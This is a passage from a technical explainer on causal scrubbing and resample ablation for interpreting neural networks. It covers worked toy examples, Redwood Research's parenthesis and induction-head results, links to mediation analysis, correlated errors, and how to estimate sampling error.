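The answer is "true" for 84% of inputs, since both digits are 3 or less 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. A shuffled label differs from the output with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.2688. The loss recovered is (0.2688 − 0.192)/0.2688, or about 29%.

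Other hypotheses about the same network give other scores:

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A represents x₁ > 3 and B represents x₂ > 3 | 0 | 100% |
| A represents x₁ > 5 and B represents x₂ > 3 | 0.107 | 60% |
| A represents x₁ > 3 and B is unimportant | 0.192 | 29% |
| The output is unrelated to the input | 0.2688 | 0% |

In the second row, the only mistake is the threshold for A. Inputs with x₁ from 0 to 5 form one group, so a source with x₁ = 4 can replace a reference with x₁ = 2. In the third row, the score is 29% even though A and B have equal roles. The hypothesis that only B matters would also recover 29%, and a hypothesis that includes both recovers 100%. A score of 29% therefore does not mean that A provides 29% of the network's performance.

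According to the appendix, the percentage is also not a true fraction, since it can be negative or exceed 100%. Shuffled labels are a lenient baseline because the network's predictions remain confident but are no longer related to the labels. Shuffling gives an error of 0.2688 here, whereas always answering "true" would give 0.16.

### Whether a feature is enough and how much it matters

An interventional effect compares two distributions of the mediator, such as aspirin use with and without the drug. Causal scrubbing doesn't make this comparison for φ, because the source always has the same value of φ as the current input. It therefore tests whether φ is sufficient, not how much φ affects the outcome.

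The correct hypothesis recovers 100% both in the two-digit network and in a second network that outputs A alone, with labels to match. But switching A from "false" to "true" changes the two-digit network's output only when x₂ is 3 or less, so the average effect is 0.4. In the second network, the switch always changes the output, so the average effect is 1.

To measure the size of the effect, the experimenter has to draw sources with different values of φ and compare the results:

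E[Y(X, M(X')) | φ(X') = 1] − E[Y(X, M(X')) | φ(X') = 0].

X is a reference input drawn independently of the source X'. The comparison gives an interventional effect of φ through the component, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for A in the two-digit network. In other datasets, other features may vary with φ, and the comparison would then include their effects too.

### Interchange interventions

Another family of tests, interchange interventions, does change φ. They make the same replacement in the network and in the interpretation, then compare the two outputs. They are part of the theory of causal abstraction, in which Geiger and colleagues treat a good explanation as a faithful simplification of the network.

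The two-digit network outputs "false" on the reference (2, 1), and "true" when the activation of A is replaced with the one from the source (7, 0). Under the correct hypothesis, the interpretation's output changes in the same way when its node for A takes the value from (7, 0), so this swap supports the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing does not allow the swap, because 2 and 7 are on opposite sides of the threshold.

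The two methods can therefore give different results. Suppose a researcher claims that A and B each represent both digits in full, and that D gets the right answer from A alone, although the interpretation keeps the arrow from B. Under causal scrubbing, A and B can only take activations from inputs with exactly the same digits, so the network recovers 100% even though the hypothesis describes it poorly.

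Interchange interventions reveal the mistake. After we replace A's activation with the source's, the network still uses the reference's second digit, through B. If A represented both digits and D relied only on A, the network would output the source's answer. The network's output differs from the interpretation's when the source's first digit is 3 or less and the source's and reference's second digits are on opposite sides of the threshold. This happens in 0.4 × 0.48 = 19.2% of pairs.

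Causal scrubbing is stricter in other respects. It gives each path its own copy of the input, so it can combine more sources than replacements in the ordinary network graph allow. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each of the methods it compares accepts some hypotheses that others reject. One reason is that causal scrubbing compares average outcomes, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, while interchange interventions compare outputs run by run.

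Causal scrubbing can test whether a component carries anything beyond φ. Testing whether changing φ has the predicted effect requires interchange interventions or the comparison between values of φ given above. Because the two questions differ, an explanation should ideally pass both tests.

### Features that are rare or correlated

Causal scrubbing can only use sources that exist in the dataset. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at three other positions. Probably only one text on the web fits. The only permitted source for that text is then the text itself, so the swap changes nothing and doesn't test the hypothesis.

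Small groups cause a milder form of the same problem, because an input can still be its own source. In groups of two, this happens half the time and halves the average damage. A hypothesis with very specific features can therefore score well simply because it leaves few other inputs to swap in. Reporting the number of available sources for each reference would reveal this.

Continuous features pose the same difficulty because the method requires inputs to agree exactly on the feature's value. If a component represents a temperature to several decimal places, few inputs will match. Redwood's researchers tried a more general version in which some swaps are more likely than others, but it had conceptual problems they had not solved. Writing or generating new inputs with the required feature would also help.

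Correlated features can make a false claim score well, even in a large dataset. Suppose two features, u and v, are each true for half the inputs and agree on 90% of them. The network outputs u, which is also the label, and a researcher claims that the component represents v. A source that shares v with the reference has a different u with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Shuffled labels would give an error of 0.5, so the false claim recovers 64%. If the features agreed on 99% of inputs, it would recover 96%, and if they always agreed, it would recover 100%.

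Epidemiologists cannot separate the effects of two covariates that always occur together either, but a researcher studying a network can often write inputs in which one feature occurs without the other. In a dataset where u and v are unrelated, the false claim about v would recover 0%. A high score supports a claim about a feature only to the extent that the dataset separates that feature from the alternatives.

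### Results on two small transformers

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and never closes one that is not open. The researchers split their explanation into three claims, in which head 2.1, for example, is head 1 of layer 2, counting from zero:

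1. Only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on their input at the first parenthesis. That input contains the overall proportion of opening parentheses, computed by head 0.0, and the identity of the first parenthesis.
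3. Head 2.1 uses its input at every position, and what matters at each is whether the nesting depth, counted from right to left, is negative there.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the loss, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific because each added detail permitted more swaps. The full hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in one run: four for each of heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 and one for everything else.

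Each hypothesis defines its own distribution of swaps, and therefore its own scrubbed expectation, so these percentages can't be used to rank the three hypotheses. The hypothesis that scored 72% was put through a harder test than the one that scored 88%, and it explains more about how the network works.

The experiment also shows how correlated features can make a mistake hard to detect. An earlier version of claim 1 left out the check on the first parenthesis and recovered 88% by itself, and adding the check raised this to 93%. Most strings that pass one version of the test also pass the other, so the 88% score gave little indication that a feature was missing.

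The second study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, concerns a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier and the text has now reached "Durs", the head finds the earlier "urs" and predicts what followed it, "ley". Pieces such as "urs" and "ley" are tokens, the units in which a language model reads text.

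An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value the head copies. In the usual explanation of an induction head, the queries and values come directly from the tokens at their own positions, and the keys come from a first-layer head that copies information from the previous token.

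The researchers tested each part separately by replacing all the other information that fed into it. The claim about values recovered 90%, the one about keys 79% and the one about queries 51%. All three together recovered 35%. They then revised the hypothesis several times:

| Version | What changed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First | The usual explanation | 35% |
| Revision 1 | Other first-layer heads also contribute, but with attention patterns from another text | 62% |
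| Revision 2 | Queries and keys use information from the last three tokens | 76% |
| Revision 3 | The previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies of the current token run without swaps | 91% |
| Revision 4 | As in revision 2, but the queries treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Revision 5 | Also, the previous-token head takes its attention from texts where its behavior should be similarly typical or unusual | 89% |

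The researchers chose Revision 4 even though Revision 3 recovered the most. Revision 3 left several heads alone without explaining what they did. Revision 4 recovered five points less but gave a more specific account of three of those heads.

For the parenthesis checker, 0% was the loss with shuffled labels, but here it is the loss when the induction heads run on another text. That loss was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model, so the whole scale covers a difference of 0.053. The improvement from 35% to 86% is a fall in loss from about 0.194 to 0.167. The texts were also selected to end in tokens after which induction tends to be useful.

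Except in revision 5, the induction study's hypothesis states only which routes matter. Each node stands for all the information that reaches it, rather than a simplified feature such as "x₁ > 3". The score therefore comes from resampling all the other routes at once, with no draws within groups of φ. An 86% score supports a claim about where the information travels, but doesn't show what the induction heads extract from it.

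### Shlegeris's doubts about the scores

Under a strict reading, any score other than 100% refutes the hypothesis, because permitted swaps should not change performance at all. Redwood Research accepted imperfect scores and acknowledged that this was inconsistent with requiring exact agreement on features. Accepting them needs some other justification, because nothing in the algorithm determines that a score of 86% should be accepted and one of 35% rejected.

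Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, returned to this problem in comments on the post a few months later. He said he had made a substantial mistake in believing he knew how to interpret "loss explained." He wrote "I don't really know what those numbers mean" about scores like 20% and 50% for the induction and parenthesis explanations, which are lower than the final figures in the posts. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but lower scores left him unsure whether an explanation was good enough to use or so incomplete that it was worthless.

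He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging each explanation by what people can do with it. For example, a good explanation might help someone construct inputs that fool the network, or distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same behavior. Such tests would give a partial score a practical meaning that the scrubbed expectation lacks.

In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the measure by far the most reasonable one available, but he thought its main contribution was negative. Redwood stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores, and he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy examples. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on many very small models. In one case, an explanation of how a network performs modular arithmetic held up well.

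## Resampling several components together or separately

An experimenter who replaces more than one component has to decide whether all the replacement activations come from the same source input. With two components, M₁ and M₂, a joint draw takes both activations from one random input x', and the outcome is Y(x, M₁(x'), M₂(x')). Separate draws take M₂'s activation from another random input x'', and the outcome is Y(x, M₁(x'), M₂(x'')).

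Resampling components together or separately preserves each component's usual distribution of values, but only resampling them together preserves the dependence between them. If two attention heads both respond strongly to long sentences, a joint draw gives two strong activations or two weak ones, while separate draws often pair a strong one with a weak one.

Causal scrubbing makes this choice many times in a single run. Epidemiologists face it too, whenever a treatment acts through several intermediate variables.

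### Splitting an effect among several mediators

Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, divide a treatment's effect into four terms. Leaving covariates aside, the terms use two kinds of average outcome:

- J(a, a') is the average when everyone gets treatment a, and each person's two mediator values come from one random patient under treatment a'.
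- K(a, a₁, a₂) is the average when everyone gets treatment a, but M₁ comes from a random patient under a₁ and M₂ from another random patient under a₂.

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | J(1, 0) − J(0, 0) |
| Indirect effect through M₁ | K(1, 1, 0) − K(1, 0, 0) |
| Indirect effect through M₂ | K(1, 1, 1) − K(1, 1, 0) |
| Effect through the mediators' dependence | [J(1, 1) − K(1, 1, 1)] − [J(1, 0) − K(1, 0, 0)] |

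The direct effect is the effect of changing the treatment while the mediators keep their untreated joint distribution. The next two terms are the effects of shifting one mediator at a time from its untreated distribution to its treated one. In the last term, each bracket measures how much the association between the mediators changes the outcome, first with the treated mediator values and then with the untreated ones. The last term is therefore the part of the effect that arises because the treatment changes this association.

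The order of the mediators matters because M₁ shifts while M₂ still has its untreated distribution, and M₂ shifts after M₁ has. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models*, suggest repeating the analysis with the mediators in different orders. Reordering can change how much of the effect is attributed to each mediator, but it cannot change the sum of those effects, K(1, 1, 1) − K(1, 0, 0), or the dependence term.

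An example from Vansteelandt and Daniel shows why the dependence term is needed. Smoking during pregnancy affects asthma only in children with a certain genotype, and a program to reduce smoking works only on mothers whose children lack it, so the program prevents no asthma. Suppose half the children have the genotype, and a child gets asthma exactly when it has the genotype and its mother smokes. Without the program, every mother smokes. With it, only the mothers of children with the genotype smoke. Half the children get asthma in both cases.

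Drawing smoking and genotype separately gives a different result. The program halves the rate of smoking, so the indirect effect through smoking is ½ × ½ − 1 × ½ = −¼. The genotype, which formally counts as the second mediator, contributes 0 because the program does not change it. The dependence term is (½ − ¼) − (½ − ½) = ¼, so the three terms sum to 0. A researcher who reported only the indirect effect through smoking would conclude that the program prevents asthma.

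The dependence term can also be of interest in itself. Vansteelandt and Daniel analyzed records of 29,580 women with breast cancer in northern England. One-year survival was 2.8 percentage points higher among women from affluent areas. The first mediator combined age and cancer stage at diagnosis, and the second was whether a woman had major surgery.

| Term | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1.3 |
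| Through age and stage | 0.7 |
| Through surgery | 0.02 |
| Through the dependence of surgery on age and stage | 0.7 |

Among the less affluent women, those with advanced cancer were much less likely to have major surgery, and this pattern was weaker among affluent women. The estimate implies that survival would rise by 0.7 points if doctors and patients in poorer areas decided on surgery as those in affluent areas do, even though changing the overall rate of surgery would have almost no effect. Vansteelandt and Daniel offer the analysis mainly as an illustration, and it reduces social status and treatment to two categories each.

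### What each kind of draw shows in a network

In a network, J corresponds to runs with joint draws and K to runs with separate draws. Suppose two components each carry a binary digit, and the output is 1 if the digits agree and 0 otherwise. Without the treatment, the components copy two unrelated random digits. The treatment makes them copy the same one, which raises the average output from ½ to 1.

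Separate draws give an average of ½ whether the sources are treated or untreated, because each component is 0 or 1 equally often in both cases. Both indirect effects are therefore 0, and the treatment seems to do nothing. Joint draws give an average of 1 with treated sources and ½ with untreated ones, so they recover the whole effect. Joint draws alone can't show how that effect divides, because J(1, 1) − J(1, 0) is the sum of both indirect effects and the dependence term. This difference would also be ½ if the treatment acted through M₁ alone. An experimenter who runs both kinds of draw can find the dependence term by subtracting the two indirect effects from the difference.

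The four terms add up to J(1, 1) − J(0, 0). For Vansteelandt and Daniel this is the total effect, because they assume that no unmeasured variable confounds the relationship between the mediators and the outcome. In a network, the sentence frame usually influences both the components and the rest of the calculation. When the sources come from random frames, the sum is therefore the overall effect, which can differ from the total effect even if the experimenter draws all the components jointly.

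When M₂ is in a later layer and reads the output of M₁, overwriting both cuts the link between them. The indirect effect through M₁ then includes only routes that bypass M₂, while the effect through M₂ includes the route from the treatment to M₁ to M₂ to the output. Vansteelandt and Daniel value this rule because it holds whichever mediator influences the other, and medical researchers often do not know the direction. An experimenter who knows the network's wiring can also replace M₁ alone and let M₂ respond, which measures a different effect that includes M₁'s influence through M₂.

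### Errors that add up or cancel

Plain resample ablation and causal scrubbing do not compare a treated condition with an untreated one, so the dependence between components affects their results differently. Suppose the outcome contains the product θm₁m₂ and is otherwise a sum of separate contributions from the two components. The difference between joint and separate draws is then

J − K = θ Cov(M₁, M₂).

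Vansteelandt and Daniel's dependence term is this quantity with the treatment minus the same quantity without it, so it is zero if the treatment leaves the covariance unchanged. A scrubbed loss has no second condition to subtract, so the whole covariance remains in the result.

Squared error always contains such a product. Let two components add errors e₁ and e₂ to a prediction that is otherwise perfect. Each error has mean 0 and variance 1, and neither is related to anything else in the network. The average squared error is

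E[(e₁ + e₂)²] = 1 + 1 + 2ρ,

where ρ is their correlation. Joint draws preserve the correlation and give the same loss as the intact network. Separate draws set it to zero.

| Correlation | Loss, intact or with joint draws | Loss with separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the errors tend to have the same sign and add up. When the components are drawn separately, the errors partly cancel, so the scrubbed network performs better than the intact one. The distortion grows with the number of components. For ten such errors with pairwise correlations of 0.5, separate draws reduce the loss from 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55 to 10.

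An improvement of this kind can hide a mistake elsewhere. Suppose a hypothesis splits the two errors and also wrongly leaves out a useful component, which raises the loss by 1. The scrubbed loss is then 2 + 1 = 3, the same as the intact loss, so the hypothesis recovers 100%.

With a correlation of −0.5, one component partly corrects the other's error. Resampling them separately removes this correction and doubles the loss from 1 to 2. Here the researcher would at least notice a problem, and could repair the hypothesis by stating that the two components work together.

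### Redwood's default

Suppose components R and S feed into V, components X and Y feed into Z, and all four are unimportant under a causal scrubbing hypothesis. The experimenter could use one source for all four, one for each pair, or four separate sources. Redwood Research considers all three experiments reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. By default, it uses one source for each pair, so unimportant parents share a source only if they feed into the same component.

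A hypothesis with more separate sources is more specific because it permits more swaps. Redwood Research gives two reasons not to use a separate source for every node. First, the result would depend on how the researcher draws the network. An attention layer can be drawn as a single node or as one node per head, which would change the number of sources. Second, Redwood's researchers want the inputs to each calculation to keep some of their usual correlations, although they are not sure which ones matter. If every node had its own source, they would immediately have to add claims about which nodes belong together.

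Under the default, the score doesn't depend on whether a layer of unimportant heads appears as one node or several, but other changes to the graph still affect it. Suppose a network computes D = A + B + e₁ + e₂, where only A and B are important. The two errors are unimportant parents of D, so they share a source. A researcher could also write the calculation as D = P + Q, with P = A + e₁ and Q = B + e₂. Now e₁ is an unimportant parent of P and e₂ is an unimportant parent of Q, so they get separate sources. Both graphs compute the same output for every input, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they contribute 3 to the scrubbed loss in the first graph and 2 in the second.

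### When the parenthesis checker scored too well

Redwood Research ran into this problem in its study of the parenthesis checker. Head 2.1 of that network tests the nesting depth at every position. Its input at each position is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that represents it), the outputs of attention layers 0 and 1, and the outputs of two MLPs (blocks of neurons that process each position separately).

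The researchers first scrubbed this input as a whole. At each position, they took it from a separate string with the same depth test result at that position. They then refined the hypothesis to say that only attention layer 0 and the two MLPs carry this result, so they could take the remaining terms from any string.

| Sources for the input at each position | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
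| One string for all the terms | 0.97 | 77% |
| One string for attention layer 0 and both MLPs, another for the rest | 0.81 | 81% |
| Separate strings for attention layer 0, each MLP and the rest | 0.69 | 84% |

These runs used a simpler version of the depth test than the one used for the earlier scores. The score rose when the hypothesis was made more specific, although more specific hypotheses usually score lower. The standard errors of the first and last losses were about 0.06 and 0.05, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

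The researchers traced the rise to strings that pass the depth test at some position but still carry a signal there that the string is unbalanced. One such signal is enough for head 2.1 to reject a string, and with up to 40 positions drawn separately, the head often received one. Taking the terms at a position from several strings diluted the signal, so the head wrongly rejected fewer balanced strings.

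They concluded that the higher scores were not legitimate. A hypothesis that allows the terms to come from different strings must also allow them to come from the same string, and drawing them from the same string reproduces the first row. Elsewhere in the study, using shared or separate sources for unimportant components made very little difference.

### Two features in one neuron

Correlated errors also arise when one neuron responds to several unrelated features (polysemanticity). *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies this in a small network whose neurons square their inputs, which keeps the mathematics tractable. Redwood Research uses the simplest case, one neuron and two features, to show how causal scrubbing treats the resulting errors.

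Let x₁ and x₂ be independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the network should output x₁² + x₂². A neuron that adds the features and squares the sum produces

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂.

The last term is interference between the features, with mean 0 and an average square of 4. If each feature is usually zero, this error can be smaller than the error from leaving one feature out. Suppose each feature is 0 on 15 of every 16 inputs and +4 or −4 on the rest. Interference then occurs on one input in 256, where the squared error is 32² = 1,024. A neuron that responded only to x₁ would miss x₂², giving an average squared error of 16 instead of 4.

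To scrub this network, Redwood's researchers first rewrite the neuron's output as the three terms above. They hypothesize that the first two explain the network's performance and that the third, the interference, is unexplained noise. They then replace the interference with its value on a random input. The errors no longer fall on the inputs that cause them, but they are as large and as frequent as before, so the average loss is still 4. The hypothesis recovers 100%, as it should, because the network represents both features despite the interference.

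Suppose we write the interference as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ and give each half its own source. The halves each have variance 1 and their correlation is 1, so drawing them jointly gives 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, while drawing them separately gives 2. The loss halves even though the network and its explanation are otherwise unchanged.

The method also requires the interference to be unstructured. If another part of the network partly corrected for the interference, random interference would no longer match the correction, and the hypothesis would have to describe this mechanism to recover the loss. For larger networks, the explanation becomes as big as the network would be if every feature had its own neurons. Scrubbing can only test a proposed list of features, so the features have to be found some other way.

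### An adversary who adds detail

In all these cases, the hypothesis leaves out a correlation that harms the network's performance. Redwood Research proposes using an adversary to look for such omissions, drawing largely on ideas from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. One party puts forward a hypothesis, and the adversary may make it more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If no addition changes the score much, the hypothesis has probably not left out anything important.

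An adversary could require the two errors to share a source, which would raise the loss from 2 back to 3. The same requirement would lower the parenthesis checker's score from 84% back to 77% and raise the loss from the divided interference from 2 back to 4.

The adversary can also add features. Each hypothesis permits certain swaps, and the combined hypothesis permits only the swaps that both parties' hypotheses allow. An example from Redwood Research shows this even with a single component. A network is asked for a binary digit that it cannot compute. On easy questions, a correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1, so the network guesses and averages 0.5. On hard questions, the scores are 10 and −20, so it outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.25.

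Under a false hypothesis, the network outputs the correct answer on hard questions. Scrubbing may then replace a hard question with an easy one on which the network guesses the hard one's correct digit. This happens half the time, so the average on hard questions rises from 0 to 5. On easy questions, half the guesses become "I don't know," and the average falls to 0.25. The overall average is 2.625, more than ten times the intact network's score. An adversary can add to the hypothesis that question difficulty matters, so that easy questions can replace only easy ones and the score returns to 0.25.

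Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem with components that work against each other. In their example, an induction head adds 10 to the score of a word, another head subtracts 3, and the remaining components add 3. The network's total is 10, so a hypothesis that credits the induction head alone appears complete if scrubbing removes the other two contributions on average. An adversary who adds the opposing head to the hypothesis lowers the total to 7, which shows that the hypothesis left out the components that add 3. Chan and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be rare, but a researcher who keeps adding helpful components until the score looks right could produce it by accident.

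The proposal was unfinished when Redwood published it in December 2022. If an adversary can only add detail to a hypothesis, there must be a limit on how much, because a hypothesis in which everything is important permits no swaps and always recovers 100%. Redwood's researchers considered limiting how far a hypothesis may reduce the entropy of the swaps, but had not worked out the details. They also expected the process to produce explanations too complicated for people to understand, though other programs might still be able to use them.

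The hardest problem comes from redrawing the network's graph. The adversary may need to split the calculation in a way that does not fit the original hypothesis, and then there is no combined graph in which to compare the claims of the two hypotheses. Redwood's studies rely heavily on redrawing, so forbidding it would exclude many useful hypotheses. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

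## Sampling error: how many inputs and how many replacements

A dataset of 1,000 inputs has a million pairs of reference and source input. Causal scrubbing can combine dozens of inputs in one run, so it has far more possible combinations. Experimenters therefore run only a sample of the possible swaps, and someone who repeated the study with other inputs would get a somewhat different score. How different depends on how many reference inputs they run, how many source inputs they draw, and whether different references share the same sources.

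### Splitting the variance

For a reference x and a source x', let

d(x, x') = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x'))

be the drop in the outcome, and let δ be the average drop when both inputs are independent random draws. Every drop is a sum of four terms:

d(x, x') = δ + r(x) + u(x') + v(x, x').

The term r(x) is the average drop on reference x over all sources, minus δ. The term u(x') is the average drop that source x' causes over all references, minus δ. The interaction, v(x, x'), is what remains of d. It is large when a source causes an unusually large drop on one particular reference. These three terms average zero and are uncorrelated with each other, so the variance of d is the sum of their variances, σ²ref, σ²source and σ²int.

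For the small network from the first section, we can calculate all 16 drops:

| Reference (c, a) | M(x') = 0 | M(x') = 1 | M(x') = 2 | M(x') = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The row averages have variance σ²ref = 0.516, and the column averages have variance σ²source = 0.547. The variance of all 16 drops is 1.234, which leaves σ²int = 0.172. In this network, the choice of source therefore matters about as much as the choice of reference.

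### Fresh sources or a shared pool

Suppose an experimenter draws n references and a fresh source for each. The n drops are independent, so the variance of their average is

(σ²ref + σ²source + σ²int)/n.

It is often more convenient to store the activations from K sources and use all of them on every reference. The estimate then averages r over n references, u over K sources and v over nK pairs, so its variance is

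σ²ref/n + σ²source/K + σ²int/(nK).

Suppose the three parts are 1, 0.5 and 1, and n = 1,000. With fresh sources, the variance is 2.5/1,000 = 0.0025 and the standard error is 0.05. With a pool of 10 sources, the variance is 0.001 + 0.05 + 0.0001 = 0.0511 and the standard error is 0.226, even though the experiment takes ten times as many patched runs. Almost all of this variance comes from having only ten sources, so raising the number of references to 100,000 would only reduce the standard error to 0.224.

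| Sources for 1,000 references | Patched runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh source each | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| Ten fresh sources each | 10,000 | 0.034 |
| A shared pool of 10 | 10,000 | 0.226 |
| A shared pool of 100 | 100,000 | 0.078 |
| A shared pool of 334 | 334,000 | 0.050 |

If references are plentiful, the best design is usually to draw one fresh source for each and use any remaining runs for more references. With 10,000 references and one source each, the standard error is 0.016. With 1,000 references and ten sources each, the same number of patched runs gives a standard error more than twice as large. Extra sources are more useful if only 40 references exist. Drawing ten fresh sources per reference instead of one then reduces the standard error from 0.25 to 0.17, but adding more sources cannot bring it below 0.16, the error due to the references alone.

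A shared pool also makes it easy to calculate the wrong standard error. Treating the 10,000 drops as independent gives about 0.016. Averaging the ten drops on each reference first, then measuring the spread across references, gives 0.033. Both figures omit the variation from drawing the ten sources at random. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95% confidence interval based on 0.033 would contain the true average in only about 23% of repeated experiments, instead of the intended 95%.

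The experimenter could instead limit the claim to these ten sources. The source part would then no longer count as sampling error, but the result would not cover replacements from the rest of the dataset.

### Bootstrapping both inputs

A bootstrap estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data already collected. If every reference has its own fresh source, the experimenter can draw whole pairs. With a shared pool, the drops form a table with n rows and K columns, and the experimenter has to resample both:

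1. Draw n references from the n rows, with replacement.
2. Separately draw K sources from the K columns, with replacement.
3. Average the drops, counting each one as often as its row and column require.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains the counting with an experiment in which participants respond to words. If a sample includes a participant twice and a word three times, that participant's response to that word counts six times. For a network, the table already contains the drops, so the bootstrap needs no further runs.

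Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, showed that this method remains reasonable when many cells of the table are empty and some rows or columns vary more than others. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites McCullagh's proof that no exact bootstrap exists for such tables, and his finding that resampling rows and columns separately slightly overestimates the variance. This happens because the method counts the interaction about three times, which adds only 0.0002 to a variance of 0.0511 in the example above.

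Small pools cause a larger error in the opposite direction. Resampling K sources reproduces on average only (K − 1)/K of the source part of the variance, so with ten sources the bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.215 instead of 0.226. Ten sources also give only a rough estimate of how much sources vary. A simple correction is the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which widens a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.26 standard errors on each side, or about ±0.51 with a standard error of 0.226.

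For a percentage such as loss recovered, the intact, scrubbed and baseline losses should all be recomputed on each bootstrap sample, because all three contain sampling error. The same error changes the percentage more when the gap between the baseline and intact losses is small. In Redwood's induction study, that gap was 0.053, so an error of 0.005 in the scrubbed loss would change the score by more than nine percentage points.

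### Using one dataset for both roles

Statisticians worked on nearly the same estimate before interpretability researchers did. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a prediction model relies on one input variable. They replace that variable's value with its value from another, independently drawn case, leave the other variables alone, and compare the average loss before and after. Model reliance is the loss after the swap divided by the loss before, so a value of 2 means the swap doubles the loss. It can also be defined as the difference between the two losses, which is resample ablation applied to an input variable instead of an activation.

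Their main estimator uses every ordered pair of different cases. For the drop in a network's outcome, it is

(1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} d(x_i, x_j).

A version that needs less computation splits the dataset in half and swaps values between matching cases, which takes only one altered prediction per case. Random forests combine the predictions of many decision trees, and Leo Breiman's 2001 method for them instead shuffles the variable at random. It does this separately for each tree, among cases held out from that tree's training, and then combines the trees' results. Fisher and colleagues show that their two estimators of the switched loss are U-statistics, a class of averages over groups of observations. Both estimators are unbiased, and their errors are approximately normal in large samples. These results require the model to be fixed in advance. For a network, this means choosing the component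 before looking at the data used to measure its effect.

Suppose 1,000 inputs serve as both references and sources, the variance parts are the same as before, and r(x) and u(x) are uncorrelated. Using all 999,000 pairs almost eliminates the interaction's contribution to the error and gives a standard error of 0.039. Swapping halves takes 1,000 runs and gives a standard error of about 0.05. A good compromise is to put the inputs in random order and shift the list of activations by one place, then two, and so on up to ten. Each input supplies its activation to ten different references, and the 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.04. The shared pool of ten takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 0.226.

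Using the same inputs in both roles can reduce the error further, because r(x) and u(x) often partly cancel. In the small network, (1, 1) has the largest drop as a reference, but as a source it raises the outputs of other inputs. The variance of r(x) + u(x) is 0.03, compared with 1.06 if the two terms were uncorrelated. A bootstrap for this design should resample the inputs once, use that sample in both roles, and leave out pairs that match an input with another copy of itself.

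### When an input replaces itself

Fisher and colleagues don't pair a case with itself, because doing so would bias the estimate. This bias hardly matters in a large dataset, but it can matter in causal scrubbing, which sometimes draws its sources from small groups.

Suppose s inputs share a value of φ, and the experimenter draws uniformly from all of them, including the reference. With probability 1/s, the reference replaces its own activation and the drop is zero. If δ_s is the average drop when the source is a different input, the measured drop is

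(1/s) × 0 + (1 − 1/s) × δ_s = (1 − 1/s)δ_s.

With s = 10, the experiment underestimates the damage by a tenth, and with s = 1 it measures no damage, however wrong the hypothesis is.

If δ_s is the same in every group, the bias over a whole dataset also has a simple form. A group of s inputs makes up a share s/N of a dataset of N inputs, so its contribution to the factor is s/N × (1 − 1/s) = (s − 1)/N. Summing over G groups gives a factor of 1 − G/N, which depends on the number of groups but not on how evenly the inputs are spread among them.

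For example, suppose a false hypothesis divides 1,000 inputs into 40 groups and would recover 60% of the loss in an unbiased test. The missing 40 points are multiplied by a factor of 0.96, so the measured score is 61.6%. The researcher then adds an irrelevant feature that splits each group into ten. If swaps between different inputs do as much damage as before, the factor falls to 0.60 and the score rises to 76%, although the hypothesis is no better.

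Excluding the reference from its own group removes this bias, as does dividing each group's measured drop by 1 − 1/s. Neither method works for an input that is alone in its group, so the experimenter should report how many such inputs there are and calculate the score without them. Small groups also cause error that repeated draws cannot reduce. If only five inputs have a certain feature, every draw comes from the same five. More inputs with that feature would reduce both the bias and the error.

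### Tests of whole circuits

A network is deterministic, so a single pair of inputs can refute the claim that a swap never changes the output. Statistical tests are useful for claims about averages or about how often something happens. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

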